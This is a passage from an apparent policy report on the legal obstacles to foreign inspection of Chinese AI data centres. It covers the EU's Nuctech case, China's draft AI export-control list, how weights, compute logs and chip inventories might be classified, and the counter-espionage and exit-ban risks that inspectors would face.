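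They argued that the Commission had no power to demand documents from China, and that the group would have to break Chinese law to comply. They cited the Data Security Law's export rule and its Article 36, the matching ban in the Personal Information Protection Law, and an article of the State Secrets Law. They said the group would face European penalties if it refused and Chinese penalties, possibly criminal, if it complied.

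The president of the General Court rejected the request for a suspension in August 2024. He explained in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024) that Nuctech would break the Chinese provisions it had cited only if it disclosed the data "without the necessary prior authorisations". The company had not shown that the mailboxes contained state secrets, or that it had applied for permission and been refused. Nor had it explained why staff in Europe could not open the messages on laptops connected to the Chinese servers. The Hong Kong judge in the Ernst & Young case had also been unimpressed by a secrecy claim from a firm that had not identified any secrets.

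The president also held that EU law, not Chinese law, determined whether the Commission's decision was valid. A company that chose to do business in the EU could not in principle use another country's rules to escape inspection. Otherwise, he reasoned, companies could defeat investigations by storing their data abroad. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation*, took the order to mean that companies in this position may have to ask the Chinese authorities for an exemption or risk sanctions from both the EU and China.

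Nuctech appealed and lost in March 2025. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*, the Vice-President of the EU's Court of Justice rejected the appeal because Nuctech had not shown urgency, and so did not need to decide whether its underlying arguments had merit. The Vice-President found that Nuctech could recover money lost to Chinese fines through a later claim for damages, and that it had not produced enough evidence that a suspension of its business or criminal charges would cause it irreparable harm.

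The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in December 2025. Nuctech responded with what Wolters Kluwer called a conciliatory statement, but continued its action to annul the inspection decision. At a hearing in April 2026, the dispute was over 21 mailboxes. Nuctech's lawyers at VBB (2026) described a central question as whether data archived in China was "accessible" to the European subsidiaries under the EU regulation. They said that exporting the data required prior Chinese approval, which is a weaker claim than saying Chinese law banned the export. The Commission's lawyers replied that companies active in Europe had to follow its rules, according to *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (Crofts, 2026).

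The General Court had not ruled by mid-June, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), and it seems not to have ruled by early December either.

### China's order not to cooperate

On May 15, 2026, a month after the hearing, China's Ministry of Justice declared the Commission's cross-border demands in the Nuctech case improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, meaning an unjustified attempt to apply foreign law inside China. It barred all organizations and individuals from carrying out the demands or helping to do so. The ministry's spokesperson called them "broad and unnecessary", as translated in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026).

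The ministry was using, for the first time, a regulation that the State Council had issued in April. *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as "Unjustified"* (Laprévote, Kaniecki and colleagues, 2026) lists the penalties for defying such an order, which include fines, limits on trade and on cross-border data transfers, and restrictions on entering or leaving China. The government can freeze the assets of foreigners who promote or take part in the foreign measure and bar them from the country. Chinese parties harmed by the measure can also sue for damages in Chinese courts.

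An order like this lets a company show abroad that its government has expressly forbidden it to comply. In 2024, by contrast, the General Court's president could point out that Nuctech had never asked for permission. Geopolitechs doubted that European courts would accept such an order as an excuse, because they have long allowed the Commission to draw unfavorable conclusions when Chinese companies withhold information. In an investigation of coated paper around 2010, Chinese banks withheld loan records, citing confidentiality. The Commission substituted much higher interest rates from elsewhere, concluded that the paper makers had received large subsidies, and won in court.

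An AI agreement could adopt a similar rule for missing records. If the operator of a site with 10,000 H100s withheld the log for a thirty-day month, inspectors could assume that every chip ran at full speed on one training job all month, for a total of about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The operator would then have a strong reason to seek permission to release the log. The rule would be harsh on a company whose government had refused permission, so in that case it would make more sense to count the refusal against the government.

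Foreign inspectors in China would have much less leverage than the Commission had over Nuctech. The Commission was acting on EU territory, where it could fine the company up to 1 percent of its annual turnover for obstruction. To inspect premises outside the EU, it needs the cooperation of the country concerned, as Wolters Kluwer pointed out.

China used the regulation again on August 19, 2026, when it barred people from helping with parts of the EU's subsidy investigation into the online retailer JD.com, according to China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026). In both cases, China objected to demands the EU had made on its own authority. If the United States required Chinese buyers of American chips to hand over their compute logs as a condition of an export license, China could issue the same kind of order. It would have far less reason to issue one against inspections it had agreed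 to.

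## Are model weights, compute logs and chip inventories state secrets or important data?

No published Chinese rule appears to name model weights, compute logs or chip inventories as state secrets or important data. Ministries do not publish all of their secrecy catalogs, so a manager in Beijing may know of an entry that a foreign negotiator cannot look up. The public rules cover these items only indirectly, and their status depends mostly on who owns a site, who its customers are and how advanced its technology is.

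The closest thing to a rule on AI models is a draft that the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed on October 16, 2026. It would add 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. The list does not deal with secrecy, but under a national standard, data about export-controlled technology is important data, so the list could also affect what inspectors may take out of China.

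### The draft export list for AI

China has two export control systems. The better-known one covers dual-use goods, and Beijing has used it to restrict critical minerals in trade disputes with the United States, according to the consultancy Trivium. The other, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, dates from 2001. The version translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of many more.

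AI first entered the catalogue in August 2020, three weeks after Donald Trump signed an order against TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* lists interactive interfaces and personalized recommendations among the technologies added then. The October 2026 draft covers the most advanced models and the hardware behind them. The main thresholds below come from Rong Zhihui's article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) in the magazine Nanfengchuang.

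| Technology | Proposed ban | Proposed restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on core data | Models trained on important data, and models that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten |
| Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work | Other agents above set levels of performance, such as coordinating 60 agents at once |
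| Chips | None | Design technology for advanced processors and memory, with a threshold at the 14-nanometer generation |
| Computing clusters | None | Networking, scheduling and fault-tolerance technology for clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips |

A model needs to meet only one of the conditions in its box. The computing threshold is high because 10,000 H100s running at half speed would take about 234 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold is also a hundred times the training limit that Scher and colleagues proposed for an international agreement. Many models that interest inspectors would therefore fall below it, though some might still qualify by size, ranking or training data. The ranking test makes planning difficult because a model could drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones.

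The draft would also ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict AI-assisted methods for finding software flaws. Inspectors testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack might encounter both. They would face less legal risk if they ran the test in China and took home only a score.

The public comment period closed on November 15, and the ministries do not seem to have issued a final version by early December. A temporary rule already requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign party take control of its owner. The Ministry of Commerce can add other cases by notice.

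China's regulations on technology trade define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a treaty inspection is not obviously any of these. But the commerce ministry's spokesperson gave a broader test in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), which is whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country. An inspector who flew home with a copy of a restricted model's weights would meet that test, so the company would be wise to apply for a license.

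Under the same explanation, installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as a technology export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface does not. Inspectors in Vienna could therefore test a closed Chinese model by putting questions to it, without a technology export license. The data laws might still apply to the records of the test, and the company could identify the inspectors and give them a tamer version of the model than ordinary users get.

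### How an export control can make data "important"

A national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, links the two sets of rules. It took effect in October 2024 and explains how to classify data and recognize important data. The standard is a recommendation, and regulators are supposed to use it when they write catalogs for their industries and regions.

One item in its Annex G concerns technological strength, international competitiveness and export-controlled goods. CISTEC's *中国の最近の輸出規制とその関連動向* (2024), a review by a Japanese trade-control research center, translates the item's examples, which include source code, chip layouts, important parameters, experimental data and test reports for items under an export ban or restriction.

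Engineers also call a model's weights "parameters", but in a list with production methods and test reports, the word more likely means technical settings, such as the temperature of a process. A regulator could still classify weights as important data, because the item covers anything that bears on China's technological strength.

Some local rules already make the connection binding. The Tianjin free-trade zone's May 2024 list of data that needs clearance for export has one entry for data about goods under the Export Control Law and another for data about technologies in the catalogue. The second entry refers to the whole catalogue, so it would cover data about any AI technology as soon as that technology was added.

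If the draft becomes final, a company in the Tianjin zone training a closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters would need clearance from the CAC, China's data regulator, for data "related to" the model's technology. The company's compute log might well count as such data, since it records how the training went. CISTEC expected exporters in this position to need two approvals, one from the commerce authorities for the technology and one from the CAC for the data.

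The 2024 list from Beijing's free-trade zone has a category for AI training data. The category covers what goes into a model and does not obviously extend to the finished weights or the compute log. The zones have limited freedom over their lists in any case. Duan, Hu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *春和景明，波澜不惊*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, that the zones must write their lists within the national classification system and get provincial approval.

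The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also regulates most data centers, which it licenses as telecoms businesses. Under its data-security measures, in force since January 2023, data can count as important because of a threat to national security in certain fields, including AI. Companies must file a description of such data with their local regulator. According to Duan and colleagues, Shanghai's telecoms regulator worked with leading telecoms and internet companies on a first catalog of important and core data, which it sent to the ministry. A Shanghai operator may therefore already know how officials classify its logs, which a foreign government would have to guess.

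If the authorities have neither notified an operator that its data is important nor publicly announced it, the operator can rely on the rule that the data needs no clearance as important data. But CISTEC cited Chinese lawyers who found the rule hard to apply because it does not specify which departments can give notice or in what form. CISTEC also worried that the Ministry of State Security (MSS) might act on its own view of what was important.

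### How the tests apply to each item

The classifications below are inferences from these general rules. Chinese regulators do not seem to have published a decision on any of the items.

**Model weights.** A private developer's weights are not a state secret unless a body with classification powers has classified them, which is most likely for a model built for the army or a ministry. If the draft takes effect, the weights of a closed model above one of the thresholds would probably be restricted technology and important data. The weights of a smaller closed model trained on harmless data would be an ordinary trade secret. The draft exempts technology in the public domain, so it would not cover weights that a developer has published.

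Training data taken from public websites is mostly ordinary data, but detailed maps, large sets of health records or government files could be important or even core data. Under the draft, the training data also determines the model's status, whatever the model's size. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the banned category as the core technologies of models trained on "national key sensitive data". If an inspector asked what a model was trained on, the answer would therefore show whether the company could legally export it, so a company whose data might fall into that category would have a strong reason not to answer.

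**Source code.** The standard names source code as an example, so code for an export-controlled technology has the clearest claim to be important data. According to Rong, a company would also need a license to give a foreign party the source code of the management system for a cluster of 10,000 chips or more. This could be a problem even for inspectors who only want to check compute logs, because they might want to read the software that writes the logs to make sure nobody has falsified them. At a large site, that software may be part of the restricted management system.

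A **compute log** could be a state secret if it showed what a ministry or the army was running. It could be important data if it revealed how a developer trained a restricted model, or if the site was critical information infrastructure, since Annex G also covers such infrastructure's configuration and audit logs. At a purely commercial site, a log that gave only the size and length of each job would probably be ordinary data. The exception is a log showing that a model passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a company may have to read its own log to find out whether it needs permission to share it.

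**Chip inventories.** The export list would cover designs and manufacturing know-how but not finished products, as the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), so a count of finished chips would not be restricted technology. The count could be important data if the site is designated as critical information infrastructure, because Annex G mentions the hardware and supply chains of such sites. The managers would know about the designation because regulators notify operators. Otherwise, one commercial site's inventory is likely to be ordinary data. A national total could be a state secret under the State Secrets Law's rule on combined data, and serial numbers from many sites could reveal how many chips Huawei was making.

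Annex G treats construction drawings and security arrangements of important facilities as possible important data. Inspectors could avoid much of this difficulty by touring the building without taking the drawings. Electricity use is less sensitive and still useful for checking chip counts. With servers and cooling included, 10,000 H100s draw roughly 14 megawatts at full load, or about 10 million kilowatt-hours in a thirty-day month, so a bill for twice that amount would suggest undeclared chips. The bill would probably be ordinary data at a commercial site, but a diagram of the grid connection might not be, since power grids are critical infrastructure.

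Military use would override most of these distinctions. A chip count that is harmless at an online retailer's data center could be a state secret at an army laboratory.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max and Horinger

Three events in November 2026 show how much the tests' results can vary. The conclusions about these events are also inferences, because neither the companies nor the government has published the information's classification.

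The Chinese developer Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published the weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). As a private company, Moonshot could not have classified the weights itself. Anyone can download the published weights, so whether the state or the army uses the model hardly matters for that copy, and an inspectorate could test it at home without asking China for anything.

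The release also took place under the temporary registration rule. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). If K3.1 Pro is as large, Moonshot presumably had to register before publishing it. The state-media account Yuyuan Tantian reported in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that two other developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad.

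Inspectors can answer only some of their questions with published weights. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. Anyone with the weights can repeat the hacking test, but confirming what Moonshot removed would take access to the training data.

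The weights also do not show how much computation the training took. Engineers estimate this by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of word fragments in the training text, then by about six. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for 15 trillion fragments and twice as many for 30 trillion. To check a developer's figure, an inspector would want the compute log. Moonshot or its cloud provider holds that log, and publishing the weights does not disclose it. If the provider also served a ministry, the log might need a secrecy ruling before the inspector could see it, even though anyone could download the model.

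Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November but did not release the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Like Moonshot, Alibaba cannot itself classify the weights as state secrets, but it can keep them as a trade secret unless a law or contract requires it to disclose them.

Qwen4-Max's weights would very likely be restricted technology under the draft. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3.8-Max exceeded 2 trillion parameters, and Alibaba presented the new model as a rival to the best American ones, which would put it near the top ten. Rong noted that Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 could not use the exemption for public technology. Qwen4-Max could not use it either. Inspectors could still test the model through Alibaba's ordinary online service, but a copy of the weights would need a license and probably CAC clearance.

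Alibaba's government customers matter more for its logs than for the weights. Alibaba sells cloud computing to public bodies, so a log of everything on one of its clusters could contain work secrets or state secrets. A log limited to the Qwen4-Max training run would avoid most of these secrets. But if Alibaba had trained the model on core data, the draft would ban its export entirely.

The third case is Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) estimated that the site had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A foreign organization has therefore already published an estimate of one of the main things an inspector would want to measure.

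That estimate does not settle the legal status of Huawei's own records, because an outsider's guess, unlike official publication, does not end secrecy. If Huawei confirmed the estimate, foreign governments would also learn how reliable such estimates are. From the exact inventory, they would learn which generations of Huawei's chips were in use and how many of each.

Huawei holds the inventory, and its customers may hold records of their own jobs. No public source establishes whether the army is a customer. If it is not, and regulators have not designated the site as critical infrastructure, a simple chip count is probably ordinary data. If the army does rent chips there, the authorities could classify the records of its jobs and perhaps the number of chips set aside for it. Inspectors might then get a total for the site without a breakdown by customer. They could compare that total with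 Epoch's estimate, but they could not rule out a forbidden training run on the chips the army rents.

### Signs that Beijing treats AI companies as security assets

How officials use their discretion will depend partly on how they see the companies. The Manus case suggests they will defend Chinese AI technology even after its owners have left the country. Manus is an AI agent that attracted wide attention in spring 2025. Its developers moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2–2.5 billion.

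Several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, according to Rong. In April 2026, the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Rong sees the draft export list as partly a response to the affair, since the list would let companies know in advance which technologies they cannot sell in this way.

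The authorities used investment law against Manus and did not need to claim that its software was a state secret, so the case proves little about how they would classify a compute log. It does show that a company cannot assume it is free to share its own technology. An executive who remembered Manus would want written permission before showing a foreign official anything valuable.

Beijing has also worried about what AI experts might disclose in person. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported around the same time that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These limits seem to have been informal. Inspectors would probably have to interview such people in China, with an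 official present.

In July 2026, commerce ministry officials discussed tighter export controls with industry. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* reported that the proposals could limit foreign access to weights, training data and chip designs. Industry participants warned regulators about the effects of such controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

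The companies seem to have won substantial concessions. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that future open releases can get automatic licenses. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had adjusted the technical thresholds since the first version and accepted many of the companies' suggestions. So the draft does not account for Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, and the company may have just wanted to charge for it.

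China also has commercial and diplomatic reasons to keep its models open. *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counted 15 Chinese organizations and four American ones that had published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. Open models have won Chinese companies users abroad who might otherwise have paid American companies, and China would lose that advantage if it classified the weights.

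In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". But Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the same speech demanded security and controllability, and that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was leaving the models open for now while making clear that it could cut them off.

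A company that publishes its model weights may still keep information about its data centers secret, because releasing weights attracts users, while disclosing its chip inventory or its customers' computing jobs brings no comparable benefit. Inspectors may therefore find it easier to obtain a leading Chinese model than to learn how many chips trained it, although the chip count is much less dangerous in the wrong hands.

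The draft does offer a model for solving this. It uses measurable thresholds and automatically licenses approved kinds of transfer, and the ministries could treat a fixed set of inspection records the same way. Yuyuan Tantian argued that risk assessments must be independently verifiable and that testing a model takes far fewer resources than training one. But it was defending China's right to set its own rules, and did not suggest that foreigners should do the verifying. The draft promises easier technology sharing to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted since 2025. Inspectors sent under a separate agreement with the United States would need their own exemption.

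## Could an inspector be detained or barred from leaving China?

Even with an export license and a data clearance, an inspector would have to comply with the Counter-Espionage Law, which the Ministry of State Security (MSS) enforces. The law allows the authorities to stop a foreigner they suspect of espionage from leaving China, and courts have imprisoned foreigners on espionage charges. None of the best-known cases involved a foreign official who was inspecting a site with Beijing's consent, so they are an imperfect guide to what an AI inspector would face.

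### What counts as espionage

China's legislature passed the Counterespionage Law in 2014 and revised it in April 2023, effective that July. Article 4(3) is the part of its definition of espionage that matters most for inspectors, since it covers foreigners with no connection to a spy agency. In the official English version, China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), such a person commits espionage by "stealing, spying out, illegally purchasing or providing" protected material. That material can be a state secret, "intelligence", or anything else that bears on China's security or interests, whether it is a file, a dataset or a physical object.

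Lawmakers added the last category in 2023. In its reports on the bill, the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee called the old definition too narrow and the expansion moderate. For AI inspectors the change is large, because the law can now protect a chip inventory that nobody has classified. The German government told parliament, in the Bundestag's *Sicherheit der Arzneimittelversorgung nach neuem Anti-Spionage-Gesetz in China* (2024), that any unspecified act against China's "national interests" was now punishable. This reading is too broad, since Article 4(3) still requires one of the listed acts, although Article 4 also ends with a catch-all for "other espionage activities".

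The word "illegally" gives an inspector less protection than it appears to in English. In the Chinese text it comes directly before "provide" and does not qualify stealing, spying out or buying. It therefore protects an engineer who hands over a log with the right approvals, but the inspector has to rely on the ordinary meaning of the other verbs. Stealing implies taking something without consent, and buying would not apply because an inspector would not be paying anyone. "Spying out" translates *citan*, which means to probe or pry, an odd word for reading a file that Chinese officials had agreed to show her. But the law does not define the term, and no article exempts authorized inspections.

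The law would therefore protect an inspector only for about what her agreement permits. Suppose an agreement lets her read the compute log for one cluster. She asks an engineer about an unfamiliar customer code, and he tells her it belongs to a defense institute. He may have illegally provided protected information. Article 4(3) also applies when a foreigner instigates someone else's act, so the MSS could argue that her question was espionage too. Most of an inspector's job is following up on oddities, and the law protects her least when she asks unscripted questions like this one. An agreement could help by allowing inspectors to ask any relevant question and leaving it to the host to refuse to answer.

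An inspector with links to a foreign intelligence service would be in more danger. Under Article 4(2), accepting a task from a spy organization or its agent is espionage even if the person never obtains any information. Implementing rules from 2017, written for the earlier version of the law, let the MSS decide who counts as a spy organization or agent. Scher and colleagues would use intelligence to help choose sites for challenge inspections, so a team might well arrive with a briefing from an American agency about what to look for. Article 110 of the Criminal Law punishes accepting a task from a spy organization or its agent with ten years to life in prison, or three to ten years in less serious cases.

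An inspector may also learn only afterward that she has seen a secret. If a case might be criminal and the material's status is in doubt, Article 38 requires the national or provincial secrecy administration to decide whether the material was a state secret or intelligence and to assess the harm. In 2001, the Supreme People's Court defined intelligence as matters bearing on national security and interests that are not public or, under the rules, should not be made public. An unpublished log from a leading AI developer could meet that definition. A ruling obtained before the visit would be strong evidence in the inspector's favor, but Article 38 does not make it binding on those who assess the material later.

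Article 38 applies only to possible crimes, so the MSS can impose an administrative penalty without a ruling from the secrecy administration. But the offense of obtaining secrets for foreigners, in Article 111 of the Criminal Law, still covers only state secrets and intelligence. An inspector who obtained material that falls only into the category added in 2023 would seem to risk administrative penalties but not prosecution under Article 111.

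### What state security officers could do during a visit

The MSS works through city and provincial state security offices, and many of the law's powers need approval only from the head of a city-level office. The table lists the powers most likely to affect an inspector.

| Power | Who decides | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Check phones, computers and programs (Art. 25) | Head of a city-level office or above | A counterespionage task; the article does not require suspicion of the owner |
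| Summon a person for questioning, normally for up to 8 hours and in some cases 24 (Art. 27) | Head of the department handling the case | A violation of the law |
| Search a person, belongings or premises (Art. 28) | Head of a city-level office or above | Suspected involvement in espionage |
| Stop a person from leaving China (Art. 33) | Provincial-level office or above | Suspected espionage |
| Refuse a foreigner entry (Art. 34) | The ministry | The person may endanger national security after arriving |
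| Order a foreigner to leave, or deport them (Art. 66) | The ministry | A violation of the law |

Device checks are the most likely of these to disrupt an ordinary inspection. Officers can order the owner to remove anything that endangers national security, and can seize the device if the owner refuses or the danger remains. In April 2024 the MSS issued procedural rules that include provisions on checking phones and computers, according to CISTEC. An inspector's laptop might hold findings from other sites or messages to her government. Article 11 requires officers to keep what they find confidential and use it only for counterespionage, but that would do little to reassure a foreign government, because the ministry also does intelligence work. Inspectors could limit the damage by bringing only equipment issued for that visit.

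An inspector could also be detained over the instruments they carry. Article 15 bans the unlawful possession or use of "specialized espionage equipment" and leaves it to the MSS to identify what qualifies. The 2017 rules list hidden listening devices and cameras, and electronic monitoring or interception equipment for obtaining intelligence. A power meter clamped to a cable in full view of the operator should be safe, but a device that copies traffic between servers works the same way as interception equipment, even if the operator has agreed to its use. Under Article 61, anyone who unlawfully possesses specialized espionage equipment can be detained for up to ten days, and the authorities confiscate the equipment. Negotiators could avoid the problem by agreeing on a list of MSS-approved instruments or on Chinese equipment that both sides have tested.

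Article 54 allows a warning, up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,350) for espionage that does not amount to a crime. The same penalties apply to someone who knowingly helps, such as an interpreter or driver. A company can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, and the limits rise if the offender made a large profit. Article 16 requires anyone who discovers espionage to report it promptly, and the state rewards people who do. Data center staff would therefore have a duty and an incentive to report an inspector whose questions seemed strange.

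### Exit bans and expulsion

An exit ban is an official order that stops a person from leaving China, though they may still live in a hotel or with relatives. Under Article 33 of the anti-espionage law, as revised in 2023, the authorities must suspect a foreigner of espionage before imposing a ban. Only Chinese citizens can be stopped because they might be a security risk after leaving. Some early accounts exaggerated this power. The China Project's *Should you be frightened by China’s revision to the anti-espionage law?* (2023) said that the authorities could also stop foreigners under investigation on that ground.

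Suspicion is still a low standard, and the article sets no time limit for bans on suspects. Article 35 requires the state security office to lift a ban once the reason for it no longer applies, but the office itself decides when that is. People can normally challenge a penalty or a compulsory measure by asking for an official review within 60 days and then suing within 15 days of the result. The law does not specify whether an exit ban counts as a penalty or a compulsory measure.

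An inspector barred from leaving China might not be told why. New State Council rules on crossing the border took effect on September 15, 2026. According to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), Article 6 requires the authorities to give a banned person the facts, reasons and legal basis in writing, along with the ways to seek redress. They may withhold all this if telling the person could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

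Article 28 of China's 2012 exit-entry law provides other grounds for keeping foreigners in the country. It covers suspects and defendants in criminal cases, as CISTEC pointed out, and also lets a court keep someone in China because of an unfinished civil case. A company that accused an inspector of leaking its trade secrets might therefore try to keep her there by suing her, unless she had immunity.

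Expulsion would harm an inspector less than detention but could still damage the inspection regime. Under Article 66, the MSS can order a foreigner who violates the law to leave and decide how long to bar them from returning. Deportation brings a ten-year ban. The ministry's decision is final, although Article 67 requires officials to explain the intended penalty beforehand and let the person respond. Under Article 34, the MSS can also refuse entry to a foreigner who has not yet done anything. A government that wanted to weaken inspections could exclude the most experienced inspectors one at a time, so an agreement would need to limit how many inspectors each side could reject.

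The 2026 border rules are harder on the Chinese engineers whom inspectors would interview. The Ministry of Commerce and other central departments can now bar citizens from leaving China if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, stressed that a person's occupation or employer alone is not enough to justify a ban. But they advised AI researchers to take particular care, and told companies to consider whether even a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. An engineer would face the same question when explaining a training method to an inspector.

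Before the rules took effect, China's internet regulator tried to calm public concern by saying that they were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travelers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But the authorities were already restricting travel by people in the AI industry. CISTEC cited reports that they had barred the head of Manus from leaving in March 2026, during the dispute over the company's sale to Meta. By August they had also reportedly kept senior AI engineers from traveling abroad, for fear that Western companies would hire them (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026).

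### Foreigners and company staff caught up in past cases

The cases below include espionage charges, an unlicensed business investigation and exit bans for other reasons.

| Person | Action and date | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Kovrig, a Canadian diplomat on leave, working for the International Crisis Group | Detention, December 2018 | Spying for state secrets and intelligence | Trial in March 2021 without a published verdict; release that September |
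| Michael Spavor, a Canadian businessman | Detention, December 2018 | Spying and illegally providing state secrets | Eleven-year sentence in August 2021; release the next month |
| Five Chinese employees of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients | Detention, March 2023 | Illegal business operations | Release of all five by March 2025 |
| A Japanese employee of the drug company Astellas | Detention, March 2023 | Espionage | Sentence of three and a half years in July 2025 |
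| An employee of the US patent office | Exit ban, spring 2025 | Reportedly, failure to declare his government job on a visa application | No end date in reports from July 2025 |
| Chenyue Mao, a banker at Wells Fargo | Exit ban, public in July 2025 | Involvement in an unspecified criminal case | Reportedly free to leave later in 2025 |

Kovrig and Spavor's case suggests that detention can depend more on diplomacy than on anything the detainee has done. China detained both men nine days after Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive at Huawei, at the request of the United States. It held them for more than 1,000 days and freed them within hours of Meng's release in September 2021. Beijing denied that the cases were linked, but few outside China believed it. If Washington arrested a prominent Chinese executive during an AI agreement, American inspectors already in China would be convenient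 targets. But China would have to consider the risk to its own inspectors in America, which might be the best protection for both groups.

The authorities held Kovrig for about five months before formally arresting him. In national security cases, Chinese criminal procedure allows investigators to hold a suspect under "residential surveillance" for up to six months at a place they choose, and to refuse access to a lawyer. A detained inspector might be unable to contact her agency for much of that time, except through consular visits.

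Global Times, a state newspaper, reported in 2021 that Spavor had photographed military equipment and supplied Kovrig with information. Spavor later accused Kovrig of sharing what Spavor had told him with the Canadian government without Spavor's knowledge. Kovrig denied spying, and the government reportedly settled with Spavor for about 7 million Canadian dollars. AI inspectors could face a similar dispute if their governments shared inspection reports with intelligence agencies, and people who thought they were talking to an inspector could be accused of helping a spy.

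Chinese authorities gave few details of what the Astellas employee had done. Police detained him as he was about to return to Japan at the end of his posting. Japan has counted at least 17 citizens detained on suspicion of espionage since China passed its counter-espionage law in 2014. The detentions continued when relations with Tokyo were comparatively calm, so they cannot all be retaliation in a crisis.

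Beijing's statistics office fined Mintz about 10.7 million yuan in July 2023 for carrying out investigations for foreign clients without approval, not for espionage. The firm's local employees were detained for up to two years, and an inspectorate that hired Chinese interpreters or technicians would expose them to similar risks. After the raid on Mintz and the questioning of staff at the consultancy Bain, Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center expected the revised law to have a "chilling effect" on Chinese citizens who deal with foreigners (Hong Kong Free Press (2023)).

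The patent office employee is the closest of the six to a government inspector, although he was visiting family. His office is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs American export controls. The Washington Post reported that he had not disclosed his government job when he applied for his visa. An inspector traveling on the correct official visa would avoid that problem. Under the 2026 border rules, a false statement in a visa application can also get a foreigner barred from entering China for one to five years.

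He and Mao were both Americans with family roots in China, and inspectors with similar backgrounds might need extra preparation. China does not recognize dual nationality. As Song and Guan explain, a citizen who settles abroad and voluntarily takes another nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality, but old household registrations and passports can leave contradictory records. An inspectorate would want to clear these up before sending such an inspector, so that officials could not treat her as a Chinese citizen and apply the broader exit rules.

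### How common exit bans are

No government publishes a full count of foreigners under exit bans in China. In a 2022 paper, the business scholars Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen identified 128 cases between 1995 and 2019, including 44 Canadians and 29 Americans. That is about five known cases a year, but the real number must be higher because families and companies often keep quiet in the hope of a settlement. The Dui Hua Foundation, an American group that works on behalf of prisoners in China, has estimated that roughly 30 to 50 Americans are under exit bans at any one time.

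Many of these bans arise from business disputes. Richard O'Halloran, an Irish executive at an aircraft-leasing company, went to Shanghai in 2019 and could not leave for almost three years because of a dispute over money that Chinese investors had lost. Nobody accused him of espionage. The dispute had begun before he joined the company, and the authorities were using him to pressure the company. A government inspector would rarely be in that position because she would have no debts or investors in China.

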